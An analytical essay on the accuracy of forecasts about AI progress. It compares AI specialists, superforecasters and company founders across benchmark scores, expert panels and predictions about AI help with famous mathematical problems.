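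Machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* that the professionals' MATH forecasts had seemed too high to him, and he thinks most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. But none of them had registered a forecast, so this is only his impression.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and these were good. He put the chance of a score lower than the actual one at 41% for MATH and 66% for MMLU, so both results were well inside his range. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he checks the reasoning he had published and finds that he had identified most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

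This is some of the best evidence that a practitioner's knowledge helps forecast the next step of a familiar design, because his numbers and his reasons were both mostly right. However, it covers only two questions, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

Steinhardt's comparison does not show how specialists as a group compare with superforecasters, who were among the most accurate people in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people from the two groups together in a tournament about threats to humanity, where they made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers.

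By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute assessed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had considered the actual AI results unlikely:

| Result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
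| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four questions. These aren't independent tests, though, because the outcomes all depended on the same progress in language models.

The specialists' lead may also have had little to do with understanding AI. In the same tournament, climate technology specialists expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists were also further off than the superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own technology, they will do well whenever progress is rapid, even if they have no special insight.

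Some of the difference may also be due to how closely each group followed the news. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Google's model had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt suggests that the AI specialists may have heard about it in time.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

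Discussion didn't always improve the forecasts. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. The specialists had first given much higher figures, then lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Stanford's AI Index later estimated that Google had spent about $191 million on computation for Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023.

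### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's forecasts of results for the end of 2025. Nearly three quarters of them had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

| Benchmark | Score at the start, including OpenAI's new o3 model | Median forecast | Result |
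|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

They did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. The revenue result is no surprise, because people can know how models are built without knowing how many customers will pay for them.

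The half of these forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be in the long run. Predicting next year's scores well is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2050.

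### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 experts, which includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy gave similar forecasts, so working closer to the technology made little difference to what they predicted. Leaders of the biggest AI companies were predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the panel disagreed.

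Few of the panel's forecasts can be checked yet, but one soon looked too cautious. In spring 2026 panellists forecast what METR's measure of task length would be at the end of the year, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time rather than 50%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the increase experts had expected by the end of the year, less than three weeks after the survey opened.

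The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in the same survey saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups expected AI to have more influence by 2040 than they had predicted nine months earlier. The superforecasters raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which brought the two groups close together.

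### Humanity's Last Exam

People don't always underestimate progress. Humanity's Last Exam tests AI models on very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%, and they wrote that a score above 50% was plausible by the end of the year. In the early months of the Metaculus question *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median of 64.6% for the same date. The median fell to about 50% as more forecasters joined.

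The highest score on the test makers' own list was 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), so the forecasts were too high by that measure. But models score higher when they can use tools such as web search, and Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The forecasters mainly erred by expecting the improvement somewhat too soon.

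Forecasters made a similar mistake on a test of reading long texts. The final forecast on elifland's (2022) Metaculus question was 80.6, and the result was 69.7.

### Famous mathematical problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before OpenAI's result on Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

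In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. The panel put the chance at 20% by 2030, according to the website Aigazine.

Forecasts on Metaculus in late 2025 put the next solution of a Millennium problem, by anyone, in September 2031. They put a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059, though only 21 people had forecast it. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the median forecast was August 2035. That question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal as well as a proof.

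People who build such systems made the boldest of these forecasts. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* discusses a 2024 interview with Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic, a company that makes AI for mathematics. They expected people and AI together to solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. They also suggested that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 or perhaps 2024, and it reached gold-medal level in 2025.

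This is the clearest success for practitioners in the record, though even they were too cautious about the two famous problems. But company founders often make bold forecasts, which attract investors, and people are more likely to remember the ones that come true. To judge founders fairly, someone would have to collect all their forecasts, including the ones that failed.

Scoring these forecasts also depends on how people worked with AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This fits Tenev and Achim's prediction of collaboration, but it would not count as a machine solving the problem without further human input, which the 2023 survey asked about.

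### Familiar designs and new ones

If knowledge from normal design doesn't extend to radical designs, practitioners should forecast well when only familiar designs improve and badly when the answer depends on a new design. These studies didn't sort their questions this way, but for some questions we can tell roughly what changed between the forecast and the result.

| Forecast | How it turned out | Change in design |
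|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU for June 2022 | Much too low | Normal: more suitable text, better proportions and better prompts |
| Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 | Close | Normal: larger models with more text |
| Five benchmarks for the end of 2025 | Mostly close | Normal: reasoning models had already arrived |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, forecast in 2022 | Specialists gave it 8.6% | Radical in training: reinforcement learning for reasoning |
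| Millennium problem by 2030, forecast in 2025 | Experts gave it 20%, and it happened in 2026 | Radical for the whole system: large teams of agents |

We can't tell from these data whether radical changes make forecasts less accurate. Forecasters thought both results that involved a radical change were unlikely, which fits the argument, but the forecasts differ in other ways too. The first three rows are forecasts made about a year ahead, and the last two were made three to five years ahead. Longer forecasts are usually less accurate, even when the design stays the same. The last two questions also asked whether a rare event would happen, which is a different task from estimating a score.

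Forecasters' worst error on test scores was to underestimate how much several known improvements would raise them, not to miss a radical change. Google's model that scored 50% on MATH was a large transformer that had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its working. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% on MMLU, used an existing design with a better balance between model size and training data.

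A better test would need many questions with the same time horizon. Someone who didn't know how accurate the forecasts had been would have to classify the design changes as normal or radical.

### What the comparisons measure

Few people in these studies build the most advanced models. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published papers, and the typical respondent had worked in their area for five years. Respondents to the AAAI survey were mostly academics. Even if such researchers forecast poorly, the few thousand people who train the largest models might do better.

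Some forecasters have private information. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant in the Hypermind contest and the institute's tournament wrote that he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Readers disagreed about whether he should have used it. One wanted the most accurate forecast possible, while another pointed out that people who receive secret results have promised not to reveal them.

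The Riemann hypothesis shows how much access to unpublished results can help a forecaster. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. Anthropic announced a proof three months later. Anyone at the company who saw promising work in between could have forecast this much better than outsiders, without being better at building models. To separate skill from information, researchers would have to show practitioners and outsiders the same unpublished results and compare their forecasts.

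Forecasters also have different incentives. Grace and colleagues offered respondents $50 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, while Hypermind paid for accuracy. Steinhardt thinks experts do better when they have to write down probabilities and can win something than when they chat in a hallway. Company leaders may attract investors by predicting rapid progress, and researchers who want more money for safety work may benefit from predicting danger. These motives make it harder to treat a forecast as a pure test of knowledge, though they don't make it wrong.

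Forecasting is also a skill that people can practise. Steinhardt's central estimate for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, close to the 80% forecast by the tournament's AI specialists. But he gave a very high score more probability than they did, which he attributes to practice in judging his own uncertainty. Even a very good engineer who has never checked old forecasts against results may know what is likely to improve and still be much too confident about it.

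For short-term questions, the number of people asked may matter more than their profession. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.
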